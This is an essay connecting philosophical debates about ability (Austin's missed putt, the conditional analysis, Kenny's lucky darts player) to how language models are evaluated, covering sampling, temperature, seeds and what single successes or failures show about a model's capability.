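# Austin's Missed Putt: Ability, Single Trials and Reliability in AI Evaluation

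## What does it mean to say that a person or an AI model can do something?

In a footnote to his lecture *Ifs and Cans* (1956), the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin described missing a very short putt and kicking himself because he could have holed it. He had tried and did not blame the conditions, but he still maintained that he could have holed it.

The same question arises for a language model, a program that produces text piece by piece. Suppose an engineer asks one to repair a fault in some code, and the repaired code fails her tests. She sends the same request again, and this time the code passes. Nothing in the model changed between the two attempts, so it would be strange to say that it gained the ability in between. But if she had stopped after the first attempt, she might well have recorded that the model can't repair the fault. Whether that would have been justified depends on what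 "can" means, which philosophers were debating long before language models existed.

### Having an ability and exercising it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) defines an ability as a power that relates an agent to an action. A glass has the power to break when struck, but it is not an agent, so philosophers call its fragility a disposition rather than an ability. Whether an AI model is an agent is debatable. In ordinary speech, though, "able to" is not limited to agents. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, lists acceptable sentences that apply it to the human visual system, a particle detector and a warmer atmosphere. AI researchers mostly say "capability" where philosophers say "ability", which lets them discuss what a model can do without deciding whether it is an agent.

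A person can have an ability without exercising it. A swimmer asleep in bed can still swim. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, cites Aristotle's discussion of the opposing view, held by some people in his day, that a thing is capable of acting only while it is acting. On that view, a builder who has put down his tools can't build until he picks them up again. Aristotle thought such consequences absurd. G. E. Moore gave a similar example about the past. He could have walked a mile in twenty minutes that morning, but he certainly could not have run two miles in five. He did neither, so nothing he did that morning can explain why he was able to do one and not the other.

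A person has an ability before exercising it and usually still has it afterwards. Each exercise of the ability is an event with a time and an outcome. Observers see only these events and have to infer the ability from them.

Philosophers also distinguish general from specific ability. The standard example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a well-trained tennis player on the service line with a ball and a racquet. She has the specific ability to serve because nothing prevents her from serving here and now. If she were miles from any court without a racquet, she would lose that specific ability. But because she has trained for it and has served many times before, she would still have the general ability to serve, which she keeps across occasions.

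A missing racquet is a lack of opportunity, but the obstacle can also lie in the person. Jaster cites a cyclist with a broken leg, who keeps the general ability to ride a bike but lacks the specific ability until the leg heals. She also cites the legal philosopher Tony Honoré, who remarked in 1964 that a typist who claims she can type sixty words a minute means that she normally succeeds when she tries, not that she once managed it by a fluke. So a general ability has something to do with success over a range of occasions, though "normally" doesn't specify how much success or over which occasions.

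All this applies fairly easily to models. A coding agent (a model that runs commands and edits files without a person at the keyboard) may be good at repairing faults in Python but unable to repair a particular fault because somebody has switched off its access to the files. It has the general capability but lacks the specific one. The engineer's case is harder. Her model had the files both times, just as Austin had his putter and ball, and it still failed. We need a definition of ability to deal with such cases, and the best-known one defines it in terms of trying.

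### The conditional analysis

The definition runs:

S can do A if and only if S would do A if S tried to do A.

Philosophers call this the conditional analysis. In symbols, it is Can(S, A) ↔ (Try(S, A) □→ Do(S, A)), where S is the agent, A is the action, ↔ means "if and only if", and □→ means "if the first were so, the second would be so". A □→ conditional may concern a situation that never happens. On Robert Stalnaker's 1968 reading, the one here is true exactly when S does A in the situation where S tries and which is otherwise as much like the actual one as possible.

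The idea is much older than the symbols. David Hume wrote in 1748 that by liberty we can only mean a power to act or not act "according to the determinations of the will", so that if we choose to stay at rest we may, and if we choose to move we may. He added that everyone who is not a prisoner in chains has this liberty. Hume wanted to show that the quarrel between liberty and necessity was over words, and Moore had a similar hope in 1912. The determinist Moore describes holds that every event has a cause and is bound to follow once that cause has occurred, so nobody could ever have done anything except what they did. Moore suggested, without complete conviction, that "I could have" often simply means "I would have, if I had chosen". A determinist can accept that, because a different choice would have been a different cause, and a different action would have followed from it.

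P. H. Nowell-Smith, a colleague of Austin's, gave the example of a man who read *Persuasion* in bed last night. He could have read *Emma* instead, but not *Werther*, because he knows no German. Observing what he did that night isn't enough to establish that he could have read *Emma*. Nowell-Smith argued that we also have to show that he has managed similar tasks often enough to rule out a fluke, and that nothing prevented him that night, such as there being no copy in the house. So far this is a sensible account of the evidence, and it applies to models with little change. Nowell-Smith went on to conclude that "he could have read it" means that he would have read it, given a copy, working eyes and a stronger wish to read it than to do anything else.

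Austin objected that this brings in too much. What a man would do depends on his motives and character, while what he could do depends on his abilities and opportunities, so "could" claims can't mean the same as "would" claims. But he conceded in a footnote that the objection may not apply to a version based on trying, where motive may be irrelevant. The debate moved roughly in that direction. Kittle points out that "choose" had its own problems, since people do some things without choosing to, and sometimes choose to do something they are able to do but fail. "Want", "wish" and "intend" seemed to face counterexamples too. By 1960 Nowell-Smith had settled on "try", and Bruce Aune followed in 1963. According to Kittle, "try" lets the definition assume less about what goes on in the agent's head, because most of these philosophers understood trying as the action itself under another description,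 namely doing whatever one takes to be needed, rather than as a separate mental event that comes before it.

The conditional analysis is appealing because, for a typical person, what she would do if she tried is very nearly the same as what she can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rightly points out that anyone who rejects the analysis still has to explain why it comes so close. The analysis also defines ability without using the idea of ability, and it matches how people find out what someone can do. To learn whether someone can type, they ask her to type. Evaluators test an AI model the same way, by giving it the task and looking at the result.

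The phrase "if and only if" combines two claims, and either could be false without the other. The first is that the conditional is necessary for the ability, so anyone who can do A would do A if they tried. Somebody who can do A but tries and fails would refute this, and Austin offers his missed putt as such a case. The second is that the conditional is sufficient, so anyone who would do A if they tried can do A. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, test this second claim with a man so afraid of spiders that he cannot bring himself to try to touch one. If he did try, he would touch it, since he would only try if he had lost the phobia. The conditional is true of him, but he is unable to touch the spider. Lucky successes may also be counterexamples to the second claim, as with Anthony Kenny's hopeless darts player in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, who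 hits the bull once in a lifetime.

### How one prompt can succeed once and fail once

Nobody can list every cause of a missed putt. Variation in a language model's output is easier to trace, because the model's designers introduced most of it deliberately.

The model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each step it assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt (the text of the request) and what it has written so far. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which engineers call sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end.

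How random the draw is depends on a setting, the temperature. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing token i is

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that only two tokens are in the running, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the program draws the first of them 73 percent of the time. At 0.5 the figure rises to 88 percent, and at 2 it drops to 62. As the temperature approaches zero the leading token wins every time. That makes the model more consistent, which is no help on a task where the leading tokens add up to a wrong answer: it will then be wrong on every run, where a higher temperature might now and then have led to the right one.

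The random draws come from a generator that computes a long, random-looking series of numbers from a single starting number, the seed. The same model, prompt, settings and seed should produce the same answer, token for token. On a shared server they sometimes don't, because tiny rounding differences, which depend on how the machine groups requests, can change the result of a close draw. In ordinary use the seed changes with each request, so the engineer who sends the same prompt twice gets two different series of draws.

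Most of the differences are harmless because a correct answer can be worded in many ways, but some lead to errors. For example, a small model multiplying 17 by 24 in steps might give "68" a probability of 0.97 after "17 × 4 =" and spread the rest over wrong numbers (these figures are invented). Three times in a hundred it writes a wrong number, which becomes part of the text it builds on. It may correct the mistake a line later or carry it through to the total. A long task has many points where this can happen. If there are twenty, each comes out right with probability 0.98, and the model never corrects itself, the whole answer is right about two times in three.

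A trial, or sample, is one run of a model on one task, ending in success or failure. The success rate is the probability p that the model succeeds on the task in one trial when the conditions are fixed but the seed varies. If the seed were fixed too, only one result would be possible (rounding aside), so p would be either 0 or 1. Changing the prompt, the temperature or the tools may change p, so a figure for what a model can do is incomplete unless the conditions are stated. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, defines capability as the probability of success given a condition that the experimenter imposes. This gives three figures for one task: the model's success rate when it gets no help, when the experimenter supplies correct answers to the preliminary steps, and when the experimenter supplies false ones.

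A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right, often with one sample per task. The score therefore estimates the model's average success rate across the tasks, and models with very different success rates on individual tasks can have the same average. For example, one model might always solve 70 of 100 tasks and never solve the other 30, while another has a success rate of 0.7 on every task. Both average 70, but the first scores exactly 70 on every run, while the second typically scores four or five points above or below that.

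*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a benchmark score as a noisy aggregate and reserves the word "capability" for a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. On that view, one failed item doesn't show that the model lacks a capability, because the model may have slipped while generating the answer, the question may have been ambiguous, or the grading program may have misread a correct reply. This is close to Honoré's point about the typist, and it makes capability much more like general ability than specific ability.

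A model can also fail because a different wording of the prompt would have worked better, or because it is not attempting the task at all, as in the spider case. Testers have to deal with both problems, but they are separate from the engineer's. We can set them aside by assuming that the prompt is fixed, word for word, and that the model is attempting the task, meaning only that its output is directed at a solution and not at a refusal or a deliberate failure. The remaining question is what the model's successes and failures show about what it can do.

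## What does Austin's missed putt show about "would succeed if tried"?

On page 166 of his *Philosophical Papers* (1961), which reprints the lecture, Austin grants "some plausibility" to the suggestion that "I can do X" means that I shall succeed in doing X if I try, and that "I could have done X" means that I should have succeeded if I had tried. His footnote to the word "plausibility" begins "Plausibility, but no more" and then gives the example of the missed putt. So Austin is using the putt against the version of the conditional analysis that his objections about choice and motive don't apply to.

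Austin misses a very short putt and kicks himself because he could have holed it. He tried and missed, so a defender of the analysis can't take this to mean that he would have holed it if he had tried. The defender might suggest instead that he would have holed it in different conditions, such as on a smoother green or in less wind. Austin agrees that this may be true, but his claim is that he could have holed it in "conditions as they precisely were". He reproaches himself because he thinks holing this putt was within his power, whereas a golfer who misses from sixty feet may be sorry but has little to reproach himself with.

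Austin then considers a golfer who says before the stroke, "I can hole it this time." He doesn't think a miss would prove the golfer wrong, as it would if the golfer had meant that he would hole it if he tried. The golfer may try and miss without being convinced that he couldn't have done it, and further experiments may even confirm his belief that he could have done it "that time". Austin is therefore making a claim about one stroke, which goes beyond saying that he is good at short putts, something nobody would dispute because of one miss.

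Austin doesn't describe the experiments. Presumably he would put another ball on the same spot and try again. If he holes 49 of the next 50, that is good evidence that he is the kind of player who holes such putts, and that nothing about the slope or the hole ruled it out. It is less clear what this shows about the putt he missed, because none of the fifty repeats it exactly. By now he is annoyed and concentrating harder, and the grass may have a track in it. The new putts have the same player, putter, distance and slope as the old one, so they can support a claim about what he can do when those conditions hold. Austin wanted a claim about the conditions exactly as they were, which no experiment on a golf course can recreate.

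### Why the conditional comes out false

The argument can be put formally with the help of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. On Stalnaker's semantics, f(A, w) is the world most like w in which A is true, and A □→ B is true at w exactly when B is true at f(A, w). If A is already true at w, no searching is necessary, since the world most like w is w itself. Let w be the world in which Austin misses, S the golfer and A the action of holing the putt:

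1. Try(S, A) is true at w, because he tries.
2. So f(Try(S, A), w) = w.
3. Do(S, A) is false at w, because he misses.
4. So Try(S, A) □→ Do(S, A) is false at w.
5. So, by the conditional analysis, Can(S, A) is false at w.

Austin holds that Can(S, A) is true at w. Steps 1 and 3 describe the case, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that standard views of such conditionals support the move from them to step 4. David Lewis's rival semantics, which allows several worlds to tie for closest and requires B to be true in all of them, gives the same result because no other world is as similar to the actual one as the actual one is to itself. That leaves a choice between the analysis and the golfer's claim. Mandelkern (2024), in *Week 3*, a set of notes for a seminar on ability, contrasts two things the golfer might say beforehand. After the miss, people may still judge that "I can make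 this putt" was true, even though "If I try to make this putt, I'll succeed" was definitely false.

The argument can also be made from Austin's own remarks, without possible worlds. Elsewhere in the lecture he observes that "If I ran, I panted" implies "If I did not pant, I did not run". By the same reasoning, if "he can hole it" meant that he holes it if he tries, then anyone who knew that he could hole it and saw him miss could infer that he hadn't tried, even though he had.

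Austin's miss can't be put down to a poor attempt, because he is willing to suppose that he tried his hardest. Kittle (2015), in *Free will and the ability to do otherwise*, discusses two cases where the attempt was poor, both from Roderick Chisholm, who reviewed Austin's book in 1964. One man abandons a puzzle when he hears the call to dinner, and another makes only a half-hearted attempt. Both could have succeeded and both tried, in a way, so the cases refute the analysis as worded. Its defender can answer them, but not the putt, by requiring a genuine attempt carried through to the end.

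The argument doesn't challenge the other half of the analysis, the claim that anyone who would succeed if they tried has the ability. Some compatibilists, who believe free will can exist in a deterministic world, have found this reassuring. Kittle cites David Sanford and Bernard Berofsky, who argue that compatibilism needs only the inference from "I would have sunk the putt if I had tried" to "I could have sunk the putt", and that Austin's example doesn't undermine it. Kittle thinks this point weakens Austin's objection but doesn't defeat it, since free will may also involve another sense of "can" that the conditional doesn't capture.

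People who test AI models can't set this aside as easily, because they often rely on the half that Austin attacks. To conclude that a model can't do a task because it tried and failed, a tester has to assume that it would have succeeded if it could. If Austin is right, that assumption is false even when the conditions were fair and the model really tried.

### Did something make him unable to hole it?

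Austin himself raises the objection that if he tried his hardest and missed, something must have caused him to fail, and whatever it was made him unable to hole the putt. The objection rests on determinism, which Kittle, following Peter van Inwagen, defines as the view that the laws of nature and the past together allow only one future.

Austin replies that the belief in an explanation for everything is modern and does not fit the traditional beliefs "enshrined in the word *can*". According to those beliefs, a human ability is "inherently liable not to produce success, on occasion, and that for no reason". He then asks, in brackets, whether bad luck and bad form are sometimes reasons.

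Part of this is very hard to deny, since people who have an ability still fail now and then. A golfer who holes 98 percent of his short putts will probably miss at least one in any fifty (the probability is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 0.64), and it would be bizarre to say that he loses the ability for a second and then gets it back. Heering defends a related point in *Failure and Success in Agency*, arguing that a person can exercise an ability without succeeding, which some philosophers have denied. Heering's reason is that agency also often consists in making mistakes: people spill water, drop things and misremember their lines. If so, the golfer may have been exercising his ability when he missed, and we need not suppose that he lacked it.

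The words "for no reason" go much further, and the history of the word "can" is poor support for them. A word can carry a false belief, as "sunset" carries the belief that the sun moves. If "can" carries a belief that determinism contradicts, and determinism is true, the natural conclusion is that golfers who say "I could have holed it" are mistaken. Austin seems to accept the conflict. He ends the lecture by saying that determinism appears inconsistent with what people ordinarily say and presumably think, though he also doubts that anyone has given the word "determinism" a clear meaning.

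But Austin could have answered the objection without denying that the miss had a cause. The objection relies on inferring "something made him unable to succeed" from "something caused him to fail", and that doesn't follow. Suppose a muscle in his forearm twitched. That would explain the miss, but it wouldn't show that he couldn't hole the putt, just as a slip of the tongue doesn't show that a speaker can't pronounce the word. If instead a hidden ridge in front of the hole turned every ball aside, that would also explain the miss, but in this case he really couldn't have holed the putt. Austin's question about bad luck and bad form suggests that he partly saw this distinction, since both can explain a failure without taking the ability away.

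One proposal for distinguishing the twitch from the ridge comes from Lewis's posthumously published notes, which Kearl and Wallace describe in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*. Lewis holds that an agent is able to do something if some simple action would amount to doing it and there is no obstacle to that action. Something counts as an obstacle only if it would still prevent the action under slightly different conditions. By that standard the ridge is an obstacle and the twitch isn't, because the ball would have gone in if the twitch had been slightly weaker. Kearl and Wallace object that the account assumes agents are able to perform simple actions, such as raising an arm, so it can't fully explain what ability is. It is still a good way to sort the causes of a miss. But it is difficult for Austin to use, because it lets the conditions vary slightly and he had insisted on keeping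 them exactly as they were.

Daniel Dennett, a compatibilist, also accepts only part of Austin's claim. According to the blog post *darn that lassie she could have caught* (2014), Dennett holds that if Austin had known all the relevant circumstances precisely enough just before the stroke, he would have seen that they excluded success. But people describe circumstances more loosely when they discuss what someone can do. The looser description fits various starting conditions, which allows Dennett to agree that Austin could have made the putt. On this view, Austin was right to say that he could have holed it but wrong to insist on "precisely". He might be right on both counts only if determinism is false, and nothing he could do on a putting green would settle whether it is.

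### Replies on behalf of the conditional

Some defenders of the conditional analysis accept Austin's example but deny that it refutes the analysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in the 2025 revision of its entry on abilities, suggests on their behalf that the analysis concerns only specific ability. On this reading, the golfer lacked the specific ability to hole that putt, as the analysis predicts, but kept his general ability to hole putts like it. The analysis would then need no rewording. The encyclopedia traces a very similar approach to Don Locke's *Ifs and Cans Revisited* (1962).

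It is hard to say what the golfer was missing. In the encyclopedia's tennis example, the player on the service line has the specific ability to serve because every prerequisite is in place. The golfer also had what he needed, including a ball, a putter, plenty of skill and a clear line to the hole. By the tennis standard he had the specific ability and still missed, so the counterexample still stands. To avoid it, the defender has to count the absence of whatever caused the miss, such as a twitch, as a further prerequisite, and has to do the same after every failure. For anyone who tries, having the specific ability then just means succeeding.

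The defender also cannot accuse Austin of confusing skill with what a person can do on the spot. Kittle rejects that charge because Austin meant his argument to apply to what he called the "all-in" sense of "can", in which a person can do something only if he has both the ability and the opportunity here and now.

Honoré's *Can and Can't* (1964) distinguishes a general "can" from a particular one, and holds that for a particular action, trying settles whether the person can do it. If someone tried and failed, he couldn't do it. Much ordinary speech fits this rule. When a friend says, "I tried to open the jar but I couldn't," nobody asks how she knows that she couldn't, rather than just that she didn't.

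Other ordinary remarks don't fit Honoré's rule. Boylan points out in *Does Success Entail Ability?* that it sounds absurd to say, "I can't hit the bullseye on this shot, but I will." If failure settled the particular "can" as Honoré supposes, "I could have holed it, but I missed" should sound equally absurd. It doesn't, and golfers say it all the time. Honoré might answer that they are talking about their general ability, but then it's hard to see what "that time" adds. His rule gives the analysis the right verdict on every attempt, but the particular "can" then adds nothing to the report of what happened, so it can't help explain or assess the attempt. The rule also makes Austin's further experiments irrelevant.

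The rule also sounds more natural after the stroke than before it. Boylan, who is mainly interested in successes, connects ability with the Aristotelian idea that the past is settled while the future is open. While the result of a dart throw is still open, the claim that the player can hit the bull may be neither true nor false. If the same goes for putts, "I can hole it this time" may be neither true nor false until the ball stops. That would explain why a miss seems, in hindsight, to settle whether the player could have holed the putt, but it wouldn't support Austin, who thinks the claim can be true even when the player misses.

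Another reply is to read the conditional as a generalisation over occasions, so that "he can hole short putts" means that, as a rule, he succeeds when he tries. One miss doesn't refute that generalisation, just as one mild day doesn't refute the claim that the winters are cold. This reading is close to what Honoré's typist meant, and to the view Vetter and Jaster examine, on which an ability is a disposition to succeed when one tries. It also suits most practical purposes. Someone choosing a partner for a golf match wants to know how often a player holes such putts, and doesn't much care whether he could have holed a particular one he missed.

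A generalisation about many occasions leaves open how often Austin has to succeed. It also doesn't make his claim true or false, because he claimed that he could have holed the putt on that occasion. Kearl and Wallace report a similar complaint against the dispositional view, that it describes an agent's general makeup, while many debates, especially about free will, concern what is in her control at a particular time. The generalisation may also be circular. Boylan mentions a proposal on which a general ability claim is a specific one with something like "generally" in front. If that is right, general ability presupposes specific ability, so the generalisation can't replace an explanation of specific ability.

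A defender could also weaken "would" to "might", so that the golfer can hole the putt if he might hole it were he to try. This condition is far too easy to meet. Mandelkern objects that a poor darts player might hit the bull if he tried, but this shouldn't make anybody confident that he can. It's also unclear whether the change helps the golfer. On the standard semantics, the closest world in which he tries is the actual one, where he misses, so the "might" condition is false as well as the "would" condition, unless worlds in which he holes the putt can count as equally close.

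The most ingenious reply keeps "would" and changes what the agent tries to do. Building on a remark of Chisholm's, Mandelkern, Ginger Schultheis and Boylan proposed in 2017 that

Can(S, A) ↔ there is an action B, available to S, such that Try(S, B) □→ Do(S, A).

The golfer tried to hole the putt and missed. But perhaps he could have tried something slightly different, such as aiming a little further left, and if he had, the ball would have gone in. He didn't aim further left, so this conditional has a false antecedent and the miss can't refute it. Unlike Lewis and Dennett, its defenders can keep the green, the wind and everything else around the golfer fixed and change only his action.

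The proposal is generous about what counts as being able to do something, as Mandelkern's own example of Lucie and the bomb shows. Lucie is looking at a hundred buttons. Number 77 will disarm the bomb and the others will set it off, but she doesn't know which is which. She can press 77, and pressing it would disarm the bomb, so in one sense she is able to disarm it. In another sense she isn't, or very probably isn't. If the golfer had no way of knowing that he should aim left to offset the coming twitch, he was in much the same position as Lucie. So is a hopeless putter, because for almost any putt there is some direction and speed that would send the ball in. Kittle similarly objects that Chisholm's version slides into a sense of "can" in which people can bring about things they don't know how to bring about. Mandelkern responds by describing the options differently. If Lucie's only options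 are "disarm the bomb" and "don't", she will most likely fail if she tries to disarm it. But the original problem returns if the golfer's only options are "hole it" and "don't", because he tried the first and missed.

### Replaying a model's run

Austin could never have repeated his stroke exactly, but the engineer can repeat her model's attempt if she has recorded the prompt, the settings and the seed. Suppose the model fails to repair the fault. If she reruns it with all three unchanged, it will produce the same broken repair every time, rounding differences aside. If she changes only the seed, it may succeed.

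Let r(s) be the result of a run with seed s, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. If each request draws its seed at random, with every seed equally likely, the success rate p is the share of seeds for which r(s) = 1. Many programs use 32-bit seeds, of which there are about 4.3 billion. A model with a success rate of 0.98 would then fail on roughly 86 million seeds, and would do so every time it ran with one of them. Whether the model could have made the repair therefore seems to depend on whether the seed is part of the conditions "as they precisely were".

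If it does, the model could not have made the repair, and the determinist's objection succeeds. With enough patience, the engineer could also find the reason for the failure, say an unlikely variable name drawn at the 212th token. The conditional analysis would give the right verdict on every run, but only by reporting what happened, as Honoré's rule does. A model that fails on 2 percent of seeds and a model that fails on all of them would count as equally unable whenever both had failed on the seed in question. Running the same seed again wouldn't help to tell them apart, because each run would repeat the same failure.

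Suppose instead that the conditions include the prompt, the temperature and the tools, but not the seed. The engineer can then carry out Austin's further experiments properly by running the model under the same conditions with new seeds. If 49 of 50 new runs succeed, she has good evidence that the model could have made the repair under those conditions, and that its failure was the kind of occasional failure that abilities allow. The conditional "would succeed if tried" is still false of the failed run, since the world most like the actual one has the same seed. So Austin's argument works for the model, which had the capability, tried and failed. But "conditions" now means a description that billions of different runs would fit, and Dennett thinks people talk about golfers' conditions in the same way.

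There are good reasons to leave the seed out when the question is about the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes "narrow" abilities, which an agent has because of its internal constitution, so two exact duplicates must share them. Suppose two copies of a model have the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), but one gets seed 7 and fails while the other gets seed 8 and succeeds. The seed belongs to the program that draws the tokens, not to the weights, so the copies are duplicates and have the same narrow abilities. Lewis's test supports the same conclusion if "a little different" means another draw rather than a nearby seed, since the generator turns even neighbouring seeds such as 7 and 8 into unrelated series of draws. For the model with a success rate of 0.98, nearly any other draw would have led to success, so the unlucky seed was no more of an obstacle than the twitch.

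It also matters little whether the draws are really random. Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?* describes a chess computer that goes through the same sequence of states every time it runs from a cold start. If it is connected to a Geiger counter, which responds to radioactive decay, it no longer has to repeat that sequence. An engineer could replace her model's seed with such a device. Then there might be no earlier cause that fixed a failed run's draws, and Austin's "for no reason" could be literally true. But the model's weights and success rate would stay the same. A Geiger counter has nothing to do with repairing code, so it would be strange if adding one gave the model the capability to repair the fault.

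For some purposes, though, the seed should be included among the conditions. Suppose a company sells a coding assistant with a fixed seed, and on a certain prompt that seed leads to a broken repair. Every customer who sends the prompt will get the same broken repair. The assistant as sold can't repair the fault from that prompt, even if the same model would do it 98 times in 100 with varying seeds. A report that the model "can" or "can't" make the repair should therefore state whether the seed was fixed or free to vary.

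Letting the seed vary is also different from letting somebody choose it. Suppose a model succeeds on one seed in a hundred million. An engineer who tried all 4.3 billion seeds would find about 43 that work, and could then produce a correct repair on demand by entering one of them. Before her search, any of those seeds would have worked, but neither she nor the model had any way of knowing which to use, as with Lucie's button 77.

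## Does one lucky success show an ability?

Suppose the model with one good seed in a hundred million happens to draw a good one the first time the engineer runs it. The code passes her tests, and she records that the model can repair the fault. In the mid-1970s, Anthony Kenny described a similar human success, in which a hopeless darts player hits the bull once in a lifetime. Kenny says the player can't repeat it because he does not have the ability to hit the bull.

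Kenny's other example is his own spelling. He could never remember whether "seize" is an exception to the "i before e" rule, so he guessed, and he was right half the time. Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, quotes Kenny's conclusion that each time he guessed right, he spelled the word correctly although he couldn't spell it. Both examples are flukes, meaning successes that come from luck and not from ability, but Kenny's happens far more often. The darts player will probably never hit the bull again, whereas Kenny will spell "seize" correctly again within a few attempts.

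Kenny was attacking the principle that anyone who does A is able to do A. The principle seems obviously true, since it is hard to see how somebody could do what he was unable to do. The conditional analysis also supports it, at least for people who try. On that analysis, a good golfer who tries and misses, as in Austin's example, was unable to hole that putt, because "he would hole it if he tried" was false. By the same reasoning, "he would hit the bull if he tried" is true of a hopeless darts player on the one throw that goes in, so the analysis implies that he had the ability to hit it.

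It is less clear whether doing something without trying shows an ability. If a man trips and knocks over a vase, we can't tell from the conditional analysis whether he was able to do so until we know what would happen if he tried. For this reason, Mandelkern calls the principle's status "touchy" on the version that lets the agent try some other action. The difficulty doesn't arise in Kenny's own cases, because the darts player is aiming at the bull and Kenny is trying to spell the word.

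### Axiom T and the pack of cards

Many philosophers and linguists treat "can" as a claim about possible worlds. On their account, S can do A if S does A in at least one accessible world, that is, a world that shares certain facts with ours, such as how strong S is and what is in the room. Logicians write ◇A for "A is true in some accessible world". The principle that doing implies being able then becomes

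A → ◇A,

which is one form of what they call axiom T. The axiom holds if every world is accessible from itself. If A is true here, then there is an accessible world where A is true, namely this one.

Some kinds of possibility don't obey axiom T. If ◇A means that the rules permit A, the axiom is false, because people park where the rules forbid it. The accessible worlds are then the ones where everybody follows the rules, and ours isn't one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that anyone who agrees with Kenny about darts could similarly keep the possible worlds but say that ability obeys the weaker logic K, which lacks T.

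This works formally, but it needs a reason for treating our world as inaccessible from itself. The reason is obvious with parking, but with ability the accessible worlds are supposed to match ours in the relevant facts about the player and his surroundings, and our world can hardly fail to match itself. Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and possibility*, considers ranking worlds where people succeed by luck below the rest, so that they no longer count. He rejects the idea because of a case like Maisy's. She is standing in front of a safe and doesn't know that the combination is 448-961-5237. In any world where she deliberately dials that number, she opens the safe by luck. If those worlds don't count, she can't even dial the number, which she obviously can.

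Kenny's second argument concerns a pack of cards, which we can suppose is shuffled and face down. He can pick out a card that is red or black on request, since any card will do. But he can't pick out a red card on request, and he can't pick out a black one on request either. If ability is truth in some accessible world, this combination is impossible:

1. Kenny can pick a card that is red or black. So there is an accessible world v in which he picks a card that is red or black.
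2. In v, the card he picks has one colour or the other.
3. If it is red, there is an accessible world in which he picks a red card, so he can pick a red card.
4. If it is black, he can pick a black card, for the same reason.
5. So he can pick a red card or he can pick a black card.

These steps are valid in K, the weakest of the standard modal logics, which doesn't assume that our world is accessible from itself. Giving up axiom T therefore doesn't block them, which makes the cards a harder case for a possible-worlds account than the darts. Kenny concluded that if possible-worlds semantics is correct about what a possibility is, ability isn't a possibility of any kind.

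Mark Brown proposed a less drastic answer in 1988. He kept the possible worlds but grouped them into sets, so that someone can do A if he does A in every world of some accessible set. In every world where Kenny takes a card, the card is red or black, but it isn't red in all of them or black in all of them. This gives the result Kenny wanted, that he can take a red or black card but lacks the ability to take a red one and the ability to take a black one. The proposal can also deal with the darts, because the player misses in most of the worlds in which he throws.

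Conditionals offer another answer, which depends on whose semantics we use. Lewis allows several worlds to tie for closest, so "If Kenny drew a card, it would be red or black" can be true even when neither "If Kenny drew a card, it would be red" nor "If Kenny drew a card, it would be black" is true. Stalnaker chooses a single closest world, and in that world the card has a definite colour.

Even an account that gets the cards right may have trouble with a case from *Abilities and Success* (Boylan 2019). A poor darts player always hits the board, but he can't control where, and often hits the bottom half when he aims for the top. If the board is divided into a million numbered regions, his next throw will hit one of them. So if doing a thing implies being able to do it, there is a particular region that he can hit on this throw. That is hard to believe of someone who can't choose between the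 top and the bottom. Boylan's argument needs only this principle and the fact that the dart will land somewhere on the board. Unlike the argument about the cards, it doesn't split an ability to do one of two things into separate abilities.

### What Austin says about success

Austin's lecture *Ifs and Cans* contains remarks that seem to favour both sides. One comes in his criticism of Nowell-Smith, who thought it would be odd to say that Smith had the ability, the opportunity and an overriding motive to run a mile, but didn't run it. Nowell-Smith inferred that "Smith can run a mile" means that he will run it if he has the opportunity and the motive. Austin pointed out that this also requires the converse, that if Smith does run the mile when he has the opportunity and the motive, then he has the ability, which Nowell-Smith's premise doesn't establish. But Austin adds in brackets (p. 175)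 that "of course" Smith's having the ability follows merely from his doing it, "according to ordinary English".

Austin was more guarded three pages earlier. He imagines a list of murder suspects, all of whom could have done it and one of whom did. Once the investigators identify the murderer, the facts of that occasion seem to prove that he could have done it. Austin uses the case against Nowell-Smith, who had argued that evidence for "could have" must come from other occasions. Yet Austin says in a footnote that there are good reasons not to speak of "He could have done it" as "directly verified" by the discovery that he did it. He says the same of "I can lift my finger" when the speaker then lifts it, but he doesn't give the reasons.

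The two remarks are compatible if we distinguish between inferring an ability from a success and observing the ability. A spectator who watches Smith run a mile sees him run and infers that he was able to. The inference may be perfectly safe even though the spectator didn't observe the ability itself.

Austin's examples also make the inference from success to ability look safer than it generally is, because people hardly ever run a mile or lift a finger by luck. More of his readers might have objected if he had written "of course" about a hopeless darts player who hit the bullseye once.

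Under Nowell-Smith's test, we can say that his reader of *Persuasion* could have read *Emma* last night only if the man had managed such books "sufficiently often to preclude the possibility of a fluke". He didn't read *Emma* that night, so the evidence has to come from other nights, and a single earlier success might have been lucky. If he had read *Emma* that night, we wouldn't need the test to establish that he was able to read it then. We would still need it to say that he could read another book as hard, or the same book next week.

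As stated, the test is too easy to pass. Kenny has spelled "seize" correctly many times, each time by luck. To rule out flukes, we also have to count his failures, and he fails half the time. "Sufficiently often" therefore has to mean a high enough proportion of attempts, not just a large enough number of successes.

### Was he able to hit it on that throw?

Defenders of the principle usually accept what Kenny says about the darts player's general ability. According to Mandelkern, nobody thinks that hitting the bull once shows that a person can hit it in general. The dispute is over whether the player had the specific ability to hit the bull on the throw that went in. Mandelkern thinks Kenny treated the two questions as one, since his remark about the darts player sounds general while his remark about "seize" concerns each occasion separately.

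Boylan imagines a terrible darts player who hits the bullseye and argues that, since he hit it on that throw, he must have been able to. Immediately after the hit, this defence sounds convincing, and it would be ungenerous to accept that he hit the bullseye but deny that he was able to. His arm and eyesight were also the same a few seconds earlier, so it's tempting to conclude that he had the ability all along.

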